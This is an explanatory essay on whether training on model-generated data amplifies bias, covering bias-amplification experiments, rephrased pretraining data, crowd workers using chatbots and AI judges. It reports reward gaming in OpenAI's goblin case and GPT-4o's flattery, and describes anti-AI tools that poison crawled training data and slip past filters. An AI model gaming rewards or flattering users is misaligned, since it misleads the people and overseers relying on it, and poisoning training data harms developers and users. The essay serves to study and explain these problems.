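Training on model outputs can amplify a bias that began with people. If each model slightly exaggerates the skew in its training data, and the next model trains on that model's outputs, a mild stereotype could become a strong one after several rounds.

To test whether training on model outputs amplifies human bias, researchers have to train otherwise identical models, some on human data and others on synthetic data, and compare their biases. Few have done so, and most of the experiments that come close involve small models and concern gender bias.

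### How a small exaggeration can build up

The following toy model is only an illustration. Let h be the bias in human data, s the synthetic share of each new training set, and a the amplification per round, meaning the factor by which a model exaggerates the bias in its data. If b(t) is the bias of one model, the bias of the next is

b(t+1) = a × [(1 − s) × h + s × b(t)]

The part in square brackets is the average bias of the training set. As long as a × s is below 1, the bias settles in the long run at

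a × (1 − s) × h / (1 − a × s)

Suppose each model exaggerates by 10%, so a = 1.1:

| Synthetic share of each training set | Long-run bias |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10h |
| 50% | 1.22h |
| 90% | 11h |

In this case, a training set that is half synthetic adds little to the bias, while one that is 90% synthetic eventually multiplies it. Even at 90%, the bias grows slowly, from 1.1h in a first model trained only on human data to about 2h ten rounds later. If a is 0.9 instead of 1.1, the loop reduces the bias, which settles at 0.47h with a 90% synthetic share.

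Real measures of bias would level off long before reaching 11h. If 70% of the nurses in human text are women, the bias relative to an even split is 20 percentage points. Eleven times that is 220 points, but the share of women can't exceed 100%, which is 50 points above an even split. As the share approaches 100%, each model has less room to increase it, so a has to fall towards 1.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a similar result for a loop in which each round adds m human-labelled examples and k model-labelled ones to all the earlier data. They assumed that a model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most a fixed amount δ, which doesn't grow as the dataset does. The total amplification then never exceeds

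(m + k)/m × δ

If models label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If they label 80%, it is 5δ.

In one experiment, a model had to label photographs with an activity and the people taking part. For activities such as cooking, where people had labelled about 70% of the participants as female, the first model's predictions were already 90% female. After 16 rounds of retraining, the figure was 97% when models labelled 80% of the new photographs, and 95% when they labelled half. The formula's upper limit in the first case is 170%, so the increase was limited by the maximum possible share of 100%. For activities with mostly male participants, the predictions shifted towards male just as quickly. But in a simpler task, where half of the pictures showed dogs, the share of dogs in the predictions rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds.

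Taori and Hashimoto attribute much of the difference in bias amplification to how a model chooses an output when it is uncertain. A model that always gives the most likely label overrepresents the majority. For example, a chatbot that always picks the most likely word would call every nurse "she". A model that instead picks labels at random, in proportion to how often each appears in the original data, preserves the original shares.

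The method of generating text matters in the same way. When GPT-2 completed sentences by random sampling and trained partly on the results, 14.5% of its output was toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the toxic share fell to 11.5%. With both methods, the model's output was less toxic than the human-written text, 23% of which was toxic.

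### The fairness-collapse experiment

The most direct comparison for language models comes from Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 short professional biographies written by people. The set had equally many biographies for each of 28 professions, though not equally many men and women within a profession. They trained the model on these biographies once and then continued in three ways:

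- In the human-only regime, they kept training the model on the same human biographies.
- In the recursive regime, the model generated a new set of biographies, trained further on them and then generated the next set. Earlier synthetic biographies were no longer part of the data.
- In the iterative regime, the latest model also generated the data for each round, but training restarted from the same earlier model every time, so changes to its parameters didn't build up.

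The model generated biographies by two methods. In the "seeded" method, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. In the "few-shot" method, the prompt contained three human biographies as examples, and the model wrote a new one. Seeded biographies therefore mix human and model text, and on average the model wrote only about half of the text.

Proskurina and colleagues tested each model on 19,600 other human-written biographies. For each biography, the model had to choose between the person's actual profession and a related one, for example between nurse and physician. The equal-opportunity gap for a profession is the difference between how often the model chose correctly for men and for women. The overall score is the root mean square of the 28 gaps, which gives extra weight to large ones.

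The base model scored 10.32 percentage points, and the first round of training on human biographies raised this to 13.18. The scores after each further round were as follows:

| Regime | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | not run |
| Recursive, seeded | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
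| Iterative, seeded | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

The experiment is persuasive because it includes a human-only regime. All 20 scores after synthetic training are higher than any score after human-only training, so extra training on biographies doesn't explain the difference. But the first round of human biographies also widened the gap by 2.9 points, about as much as the first seeded recursive round did (2.7 points).

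Some of the changes clearly followed stereotypes. After the first round of human data, the model recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses, and after five seeded recursive rounds the gap had grown to 43 points. For attorneys, where the alternative answer was "paralegal", the model recognised women less often than men, and the gap grew from 21 to 49 points.

Other professions fluctuated too much to show a trend. The gap for physicians was 5 points in the third round, 44 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. Because the overall score squares the gaps, five professions account for more than 70% of the total that produced the peak score of 20.37. The results have no margins of error, so much of the jump from 15.90 to 20.37 could be due to chance.

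### Whether fairness fails first

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear, which they call "fairness collapse". They base this partly on perplexity, which kept improving, from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded recursive regime. But they measured it on each round's own training data. Models tend to generate predictable text, so perplexity could fall even while a model got worse at predicting human writing. Shumailov and colleagues found that perplexity on real text rose in their experiment.

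Scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, also fell in the seeded recursive regime, from 42.14% to 32.08%. The timing partly supports the conclusion, because the gap widened in the first round while MMLU scores hardly changed. But the largest jump in the gap came in the fourth round, when MMLU scores had already dropped to 33.82%.

In the human-only regime, the MMLU score fell to 34.57% after the same number of rounds, almost as far as it did with synthetic data. Narrow training on biographies probably caused most of the loss, which makes MMLU a poor sign of model collapse in this experiment. The similar drop also strengthens the evidence on fairness, because the two models lost about the same amount of general knowledge, but the gap was 20.37 for the model trained on synthetic data and 12.57 for the other.

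The iterative regime best supports the conclusion. After one seeded round, MMLU was unchanged at 42.16% and the gap had grown to 17.51. After four more rounds, the gap was 17.92. Synthetic data raised the gap immediately, but the gap didn't keep growing as the toy model predicts for a feedback loop with *a* > 1.

In the few-shot recursive regime, the gap peaked in the second round and then shrank almost to its level after training on human data. The later drop probably reflects a less capable model rather than a fairer one. Its MMLU score had fallen to 24.63%, about what guessing among four options would give, and it identified professions less accurately. A model that answers "nurse" for every nurse and every physician, whatever the biography says, shows no gap between men and women.

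Other bias tests gave mixed results. On CrowS-Pairs, the seeded recursive model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 57.81% of pairs before synthetic training, 61.25% after one round and 55.63% after five. On SoFA, which compares how probable a model finds stereotyped statements about different groups, the model's bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. The study doesn't report results from either test for the human-only regime, so some of the SoFA increase might have happened without synthetic data.

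The experiment is good evidence that training on synthetic biographies made this small model treat men and women more unequally than training on human-written ones did. It is much weaker evidence that the effect compounds from round to round.

### Longer loops

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes a series of image classifiers, each trained on labels that the previous one had assigned. On pictures of digits, where colours stood in for social groups, accuracy dropped by 10% to 15% over 40 generations and the gap between the groups' results widened.

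Wyllie and colleagues also trained each image generator on the previous generator's pictures. Starting from a collection of celebrity photographs, one of the two gender groups eventually disappeared from the output, much as a rare word can be lost. Which group gains is hard to predict. One series of generators trained on digits converged on a shape like an 8, which happened to fall in the class the researchers had defined as favourable, the digits from 5 to 9. With another collection of faces, the generated images deteriorated badly but kept their balance of groups.

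Using real data for half of the training set slowed the damage considerably. Choosing training examples so that groups and labels were more evenly represented also usually reduced unfairness. The harm was easy to overlook when the team scored each classifier against labels from the previous one. Accuracy was then close to 100% and unfairness close to zero, because both classifiers made the same mistakes.

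Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 repeatedly on its own output. The model's continuations of political text leaned right, and the lean grew over the rounds. The first version of the paper reported that keeping original data in the training set reduced both this bias and model collapse. A later version reported that the bias could keep growing even when such measures limited collapse. Because the versions disagree, it is risky to rely on either finding about prevention, but both treat the growth of bias and the loss of quality as separate problems.

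### Deliberately biased synthetic data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, varied the share of biased synthetic data in the training set from zero to half. They use the term "bias inheritance" for bias passed on through such data. In the gender experiments, Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, wrote biographies of people in six professions, mostly from prompts designed to introduce bias. They mixed these with human-written biographies and fine-tuned the same model on 3,600 examples in total.

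Adding the biased biographies made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also raised the salaries the model suggested for both, but more for men. In another experiment, half of each round's data came from a prompt that didn't mention gender. Over several rounds, the model became worse at identifying everyone's profession, and its suggested salaries rose for men and fell for women, so a developer could widen a pay gap without asking for biased text.

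The result did not carry over to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 human biographies with biased synthetic ones, the model's suggested salaries fell for men and rose for women. They suspect OpenAI's earlier fairness training made the model sensitive to gender bias, so biased examples pushed it towards favouring women. The amplification factor a can't be a fixed property of synthetic data if similar biographies move two models in opposite directions.

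The experiment also had no group trained on equally biased human biographies. It shows that adding biased synthetic text can worsen a model, but human text with the same bias might have worsened it just as much.

### Cases with little amplification, or less bias

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found that synthetic data mostly did not reinforce a reading shortcut, although they had expected it to. The shortcut has nothing to do with social groups. It appears in a task where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Many models answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first, so they might wrongly infer "the clerk thanked the judge" from "the judge thanked the clerk". MultiNLI is a general collection of such sentence pairs, and HANS is a test designed to expose the shortcut.

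In one experiment, researchers trained a copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to generate new MultiNLI-style examples. They then fine-tuned other copies, taken from six stages of training, on equal amounts of original or synthetic examples. The expected pattern, better scores on MultiNLI and worse ones on HANS, clearly appeared at only one of the six stages. Fine-tuning on original examples usually improved HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than fine-tuning on synthetic examples, but the difference was smaller than expected.

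The datasets suggest that this was because the shortcut was hardly more reliable in the synthetic data than in the original. Complete word overlap was more than twice as common in the synthetic examples, but when it occurred, "yes" was the right answer in 92% of synthetic cases and 90% of original ones. To check that their test could detect a problem, Zhang and Pavlick also selected synthetic examples in which the shortcut always worked. Models trained on these failed nearly all of the hard HANS cases. The harm thus depended on how skewed the data was, although a single round of training can't rule out bias building up slowly over several rounds.

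Synthetic text can be less biased than its human source. For *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025), the Indian company Krutrim generated 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. The team trained word embeddings on Hindi web pages and on textbook-style text that models had generated from those pages, then used the WEAT association test to measure stereotypes about Hindus and Muslims. The effect size was 1.43 for the web pages and 1.14 for the generated text.

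The improvement was modest, and other styles of synthetic text were worse, with how-to guides reaching 1.73. WEAT is also a poor guide to how strong a bias is or how a trained model will behave. Manoj and colleagues trained two matching 1-billion-parameter language models, one on Indian-language web text and one on their synthetic text, but they compared the models' abilities and not their biases. Running bias tests on those two models would have come close to directly testing whether training on synthetic text amplifies bias.

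A model may also pull text towards its own level of bias, whether the starting material is more biased or less. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 2B write new instructions based on earlier ones for three rounds, without retraining it. They counted an instruction as biased if it was much closer to typical male-associated examples than to female-associated ones, or the reverse. The share of biased instructions rose from 8% to 10.9% with one starting set and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% with another.

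Kattamuri and colleagues think both sets would settle at the model's own level, between 11% and 13%. The second set was still far from that after three rounds, and a measure based on stereotyped word pairs behaved differently. But if Kattamuri and colleagues are right, the toy model lacks a term for the bias a model already has from earlier training. Synthetic data would then amplify human bias that is weaker than the model's own and dilute bias that is stronger.

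Adding gender-swapped prompts, such as ones about male nurses and female engineers, cut the bias score of a simple classifier trained on the data by 91% on average. However, the score is hard to interpret because, without the swaps, it was lowest for the most biased starting set.

Cho and colleagues found a similar benefit without such balancing. Training on stories and code from an ordinary teacher model made their student models slightly less biased.

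### Errors in scores and survey answers

A model's judgements are sometimes skewed in a way that has little to do with the human bias under study. *Cyborg Data* (2025) describes an essay-grading system trained on a mix of human and model scores. When models supplied 80% to 90% of the scores, grades fell for every demographic group because the scoring model was harsher than the human graders. This distorted the training data, but lower grades for everyone don't by themselves mean a wider gap between groups.

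Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, compared the errors in human and synthetic data without training a model on either. They asked six language models to answer 15 questions from the World Values Survey as people of different ages, classes and education levels in four countries. They then compared the models' average answers, and those of small human samples, with the full survey's averages. A single person was closer than the models 47.5% of the time, and a random sample of 16 people was closer more than 86% of the time. Most unrepresentative samples, such as people from one social class, were also closer more than half the time.

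Even a poor human sample was usually the better choice for estimating public opinion. But the comparison favours people, because the benchmark consisted of human answers to the same survey. If respondents generally present themselves as more tolerant than they are, the small samples and the benchmark both contain that error, so comparing them can't expose it.

### What a decisive experiment would need

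None of these studies separates the effect of the data's origin from the effect of how biased the data is. Doing so would require human and synthetic datasets with the same topics, length and measured bias. If models trained on each ended up equally biased, origin would matter only through its effect on the data's bias. A second comparison, between ordinary human data and ordinary synthetic data, would show how much bias is added in practice when a model generates the data.

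The loop would have to run for at least ten rounds, with synthetic shares such as 0%, 50%, 90% and 100%, because the toy model predicts very different results across these shares. The human-only group should receive new human text each round and, in a separate run, repeated text, because repetition alone reduced general knowledge in the fairness-collapse experiment. Each regime would also need several independent training runs. In the nurse example, the toy model predicts a long-run bias of 22 points with no synthetic data and 24.4 with 50%, a difference too small to distinguish from swings like those in the physician results.

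Researchers should run all the tests, including perplexity, on human-written material that never enters the loop. To check whether fairness fails first, they would have to decide in advance how large a decline in each measure counts as failure. They should also report accuracy for each group separately, because a gap between groups can close when the model is merely guessing, which isn't an improvement.

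The models should come from several families, since Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini moved in opposite directions, and some should be trained from scratch so that the researchers know what human text is in the training data. Training large models this way for ten rounds would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to first measure *a* after one round for many models, biases and generation settings, and then run all ten rounds only where *a* is clearly above 1.

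## Whether the distinction survives in real training pipelines

Comparing human with synthetic data requires a reasonably pure supply of each, which commercial pipelines rarely have. Models rewrite and filter human-written pages, and people write the prompts, principles and rewards that shape what models generate. Tracing how a harm entered such data therefore requires identifying what people and models each contributed.

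### Human facts in a model's words

Rephrasing probably produces more mixed text than any other method. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example. According to the original text, California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly one-fifth of it from solar power. The model's version keeps the state, the year and both figures but changes most of the other words. If the original figures were wrong, the new text repeats a human error, but if the model had changed "nearly one-fifth" to "over one-fifth", it would have introduced the error itself. Rephrasing can also preserve a stereotype from the original, and the model's wording can add a uniform style or hidden traits.

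*Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes a pretraining dataset that the chip company Nvidia built partly in this way. About 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. Tramel, who works at Nvidia, estimates that rephrasing on this scale with a 12-billion-parameter model takes only about 15% as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset.

One of the Nemotron-CC prompts is for rewriting text in the formal English of Wikipedia. Rewriting a page of African American English this way would remove the dialect but keep the facts, so a corpus can lose a dialect even when people supplied all the information in it.

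For a later model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports another 2.1 trillion tokens of rephrased text, based on Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to mid-2025. Models had almost certainly written some of the newer pages, so neither the wording nor the content of the text based on those pages was human. Nvidia also translated pages from nine languages into English. After training had begun, the team found that its quality classifiers were giving high scores to uninformative translations, such as advertisements and everyday conversations. The originals were presumably human and the translations synthetic, but the mistake was in how the translations were selected.

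With other methods, the model supplies information as well as wording. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model identify the purpose of a mediocre web page, reason about how to achieve it, and write a better version. They kept the top 10% of the results. About 82% of the texts they added came from pages that a standard filter would have discarded. For 7-billion-parameter models, adding the rewritten texts to the best original pages raised the average benchmark score by 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the supply of web pages raised it by 0.5 points. But a reader can't tell which statements come from the original page and which come from the Llama model's own knowledge.

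In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) present FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. They tested prompts that turn web pages into tables, question-and-answer lists, tutorials, or mathematical word problems. A model turning a page about a bakery into a word problem may have to invent the number of loaves. That invention is harmless in an exercise but would be a false statement in an article about the bakery.

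### A model pretrained on human text

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-generated data. Microsoft chose not to add text from language models during pretraining, and it drew the 3.55 trillion tokens for midtraining from the same corpus. It also did not train the model on answers from other companies' models.

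The developers wanted the model to learn from human knowledge instead of imitating existing AI systems. They argue that imitation gives a model abilities faster but makes it harder to steer and less robust when training continues for a long time. They present this as a design principle. Testing it would require a second model, trained the same way but on synthetic text.

To avoid synthetic text, Microsoft AI also had to remove AI text from a web crawl that ran until September 2025. It scored pages with its own detector, inspected the results by hand, and removed whole domains that contained a lot of AI text. He and Govindan found that judging many pages together is more reliable than judging them one at a time. But filtering by domain can leave AI-written pages in the data if they are on mostly human-written websites, and it also discards the human-written pages on mostly AI-written websites.

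Code is a larger gap. It made up 55% of the pretraining mix and came mostly from public GitHub repositories up to June 2025, by which time many programmers were already using AI assistants. The code filters that Microsoft AI lists remove things like data dumps and files generated by conventional software, but they would not catch a function that a programmer had copied from a chatbot. The company claims only "an effort to avoid and remove AI-generated content", not that the data contains none.

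Models also helped choose which human text to keep. One discarded the lowest-scoring 70% of general English web pages. Another, from Alibaba, graded pages about programming, using instructions the developers had refined with about 2,000 human labels. When a language model extracted the useful parts of a scientific page, it could keep or remove sections but not write new ones, which kept its wording out of the data. A filter could still remove a dialect or an unusual style.

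The restriction on synthetic data ended with midtraining. During reinforcement learning, the developers collected about a million of the model's own worked solutions, fine-tuned an earlier version on them and resumed training from there. They warn that using much larger sets of solutions in this deliberate feedback loop could narrow the model's output, which is a familiar problem. Solutions from several late stages of training also worked better than solutions from the final stage alone, possibly because they were more varied. Models wrote about 130,000 practice tasks for using software tools, and AI judges scored many of the answers. The claim about human-generated data therefore covers the base model's training data, while much of the later training used synthetic data.

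### Who answers when people are paid to

Labels and ratings collected from people may come from models too. In crowdsourcing, researchers and companies pay people online to write answers or label examples. A worker can give the task to a chatbot and submit its output.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of these 100 had noticed workers using language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Earlier studies they cite estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used models to produce text, and in one of them 34% of participants admitted it. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to answer parts of this survey.

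Most researchers who noticed such answers excluded them, but 13.6% kept them without any special treatment. Since 38 of the 100 had collected answers to train machine learning models, some of this text has probably entered training sets as human data. (The survey covered written answers. Workers who only choose a label leave no writing style to give them away, so that kind of cheating is harder to notice.)

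Model-written labels are not necessarily less accurate than human ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from published studies with language models and 165 crowd workers. The models agreed with the original human coders about as often as human coders agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the original coders less often. A crowd worker who secretly used a chatbot might therefore have submitted better labels than one who didn't.

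The harm comes from losing independent opinions. Suppose five workers each label an example correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then correct 94% of the time. If all five submit the same answer from a chatbot that is also correct 80% of the time, the vote is correct only 80% of the time. The vote is also unanimous, so the researcher sees strong agreement where there is only one opinion. A researcher who knew that a model had supplied the labels could have asked several models, or paid for only one answer.

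### Model judges and human principles

When a developer uses a model as a judge, people usually decide what counts as a good answer and the model applies their criteria. For example, Microsoft AI wrote a style guide that calls for warmth without flattery, and had AI judges grade answers for style on a scale from 0 to 2. Harm can come from badly written criteria or from preferences of the judge that the criteria don't mention.

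One such preference is for model-written text. Laurito and colleagues showed five models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models strongly preferred the model-written ones. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

This could mean that each model favours its own writing, or that they all like the same kind of text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the experiment to separate the two explanations. Since the same five models had served as writers and judges, the results for each type of text formed a five-by-five grid. The analysis divides each result into parts:

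share choosing the model's text = average + appeal of the writer + leaning of the judge + γ + noise

The term γ appears only where a model judges its own writing. It equals the average of those five results minus the average of the other 20. For products, that is 78.8% − 77.5%, or 1.3 percentage points. Over all three types of text, γ was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the data show no clear preference for a model's own writing. The test would probably have detected an effect of 5 points but could have missed a much smaller one.

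Other tests do find that models overrate their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' scores with more reliable reference judgements and found this bias, though it was weaker in larger models. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, however, the preference shared across models was by far the larger effect, so switching to another company's judge is unlikely to remove it. Such a judge would probably favour a rephrased copy of a human-written page even when the original was better.

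In the training of MAI-Thinking-1, human and model judgements each had faults that the other helped correct. In one check, the reward model, which was trained only on human preferences, gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft AI's safety rules. The company therefore gave the lowest reward to any answer that an AI safety judge marked as a violation, regardless of the reward model's score. The AI judges tended to give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers, and the company used the human-trained reward model and automatic checks to counter this.

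### People who write like models, and people who write against them

When a person drafts an article and asks a chatbot to polish it, the person supplies the information and some of the wording. Velutharambath and colleagues cite studies in which help from a model made different people's writing more similar, and in which even light editing changed a text's meaning and voice. Articles with human authors can therefore make a training set more uniform. People who read chatbot answers every day may also pick up the phrasing and use it when writing alone. A complete record of such a text would correctly show that a person wrote every word, although some of the phrasing came from a model. The studies of assisted writing don't show how often people pick up phrasing this way.

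Some people deliberately fill the web with bad machine-generated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that opponents of AI use against the crawlers that collect training data. A "tarpit" traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain, a service, supplies plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers found faults such as broken logic or invented facts in 66.5% of its code samples, but 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of the tarpit pages passed the text filters at first, but 91.9% did after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

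Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a tiny fraction of the billions of pages in these collections. Knowing the text's origin would help, because a detector that recognised it as synthetic could remove it. But people intended the errors in it, so a harmful intention can reach a model through synthetic text, much as a human stereotype can.

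### The goblins in ChatGPT

In the best-documented mixed failure in a commercial system, several OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. It found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

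The habit grew with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI found that this personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would not have concentrated the mentions in one personality this way.

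The instructions explained only part of the habit. OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher. The reward favoured a playful style, and creature metaphors earned high scores without anyone intending it.

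Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions increased under the Nerdy personality, they rose by almost the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the rewarded answers contained the tic and the model began to produce it more often. Some of the model's answers then became fine-tuning examples, which made it still more likely to produce the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant.

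In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the goblin mentions.

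This case doesn't fit neatly into either category, human-generated or synthetic. People designed the personality and its reward, but the answers and the fine-tuning examples taken from them were synthetic. Goblin metaphors presumably came from human writing originally, but ordinary human writing doesn't explain why one personality used them so much. The reward is the best-supported cause, because it directly favoured the creature words and the habit was strongest where the reward applied. Reusing the answers probably made the habit more persistent, but OpenAI has not published a comparison between models trained with and without them, so the size of that effect is unknown.

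The flattery in GPT-4o also came from a badly designed reward, although its signal came from users' ratings, whereas the company had designed the signal that led to the goblins. In both cases, training strengthened whatever earned a high score. Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to notice and count. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers could spread overconfidence in the same way, and a search for a few odd words would not find it.

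### Why origin still matters

These cases show that whether data are human or synthetic is a poor explanation of harm. The labels can still be useful, because a developer who knows which data are synthetic can give them less weight. Theoretical work suggests that this sometimes makes a large difference.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied a learner that accumulates data over many rounds. After the first round, a share α of each new batch comes from the learner's previous model, and the learner can't tell which examples these are. In the simplest case, the learner only has to estimate an average. If it gives every example the same weight, the variance of its estimate after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to

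1/t if α is at most 1/2

1/t^(2(1 − α)) if α is between 1/2 and 1

With mostly human data, doubling the number of rounds halves the variance. When 90% of each new batch is synthetic, the variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power 0.2, so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds. When every new batch is entirely synthetic, the variance rises, as in the bell-curve example of accumulation, and the learner would do better to ignore everything after the first batch. Amin and colleagues prove that giving the first batch extra weight also helps when the later batches contain a small share of human data. The learner only needs to know which batch came first, much as a developer knows which web pages a crawler collected before ChatGPT existed.

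Equal treatment can fail completely when the task is to classify examples. Suppose one rare kind of case is missing from the original data, and the first model guesses its label wrongly. Each time the case turns up later, it has the wrong label with probability α, because the previous model supplied it, and the right label with probability 1 − α. A learner that trusts the majority corrects itself only if right labels catch up with wrong ones. If α is above 1/2, the chance that they never do is

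α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1

This is 20% when 60% of the new labels are synthetic and 80% when 90% are synthetic. The error can therefore last forever, even if correct human labels keep arriving. As with vanishing words, the danger is greatest for whatever is rare in the original data.

Amin and colleagues also show that a better method can succeed without a record of each example's source, as long as some human data keep arriving. If the learner still has its previous model, it can compare that model's answer with each new label. When the two differ, the label must have come from the real world, because a synthetic label would match the previous model's answer. The learner can use these disagreements to find its errors.

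The proof assumes that real labels are always correct and that all synthetic ones come from a single known model. The method also requires a known α, and the proof ignores how much computation is needed. On the web, many models generate text and people make mistakes, so a disagreement could have many causes. The result still shows that partial knowledge of origin can be enough. The date of a crawl, the name of the generating model, or an estimate of how much of a collection is synthetic can be useful when nobody can label the individual documents.

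The name of the model that generated a synthetic dataset also shows whether that model is closely related to the one being trained, which is when hidden traits pass most easily between them. Recording the name when the text is generated takes almost no effort, whereas detectors are often unreliable later at telling even whether a person or a model wrote the text.

### Information, wording, selection and score

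A more detailed record would state who supplied the information, who chose the words, who selected the example for training and who scored it. The cases above then look quite different from each other:

| Data | Information | Wording | Selection | Score used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased page in Nemotron-CC | Mostly people | Model | Mostly classifiers | None |
| Web page used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 | Mostly people | Mostly people | Mostly models | None |
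| Crowd worker's answer copied from a chatbot | Model | Model | Researcher | Usually none |
| Poison Fountain code | Model, with errors that people wanted | Model | Filters that check form | None |
| ChatGPT answer with a goblin | User and model | Model | OpenAI's training process | Reward designed by OpenAI |

The columns suggest different remedies. A developer can check false information against a source, vary the prompts or generating models if the wording is too uniform, and examine what a filter has removed. The remedy for a bad reward is to change it, because deleting goblins from the data would not stop the model from learning to produce more of them.

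The four-part record also distinguishes between datasets that are all called "synthetic". Niklaus and colleagues trained small models on several existing datasets and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. A well-filtered web dataset scored 13.8. Two collections of rewritten web pages, one from Nemotron-CC and the other made with the method of Nguyen and colleagues, scored about 13.5. Cosmopedia, an attempt to reproduce generated textbooks, scored 10.3. One would expect this pattern if human information were what made the data valuable.

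Other results from the same experiments don't fit that explanation. SYNTH, whose facts came from Wikipedia, scored 10.0, slightly below the generated textbooks. It draws on fewer than 60,000 articles, so the variety of the source material may matter as much as who wrote it. Among the new prompts for rewriting web pages, the one that produced word problems scored highest, at 15.3, although it gives the model the most freedom to invent. The benchmarks included school mathematics, which may have favoured it. Of two prompts that kept to the facts of the page, the one that produced questions and answers scored 14.6 and the one that produced textbook-style extracts scored 11.8.

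The record is therefore better for locating the source of a harm than for predicting how useful a dataset will be. It doesn't show how biased the information is or how narrow the wording is, so developers still have to measure both. Keeping the record is practical only for data that a developer generates, buys or scores, because usually nobody knows who supplied the facts on a crawled page or how much a chatbot changed the words.
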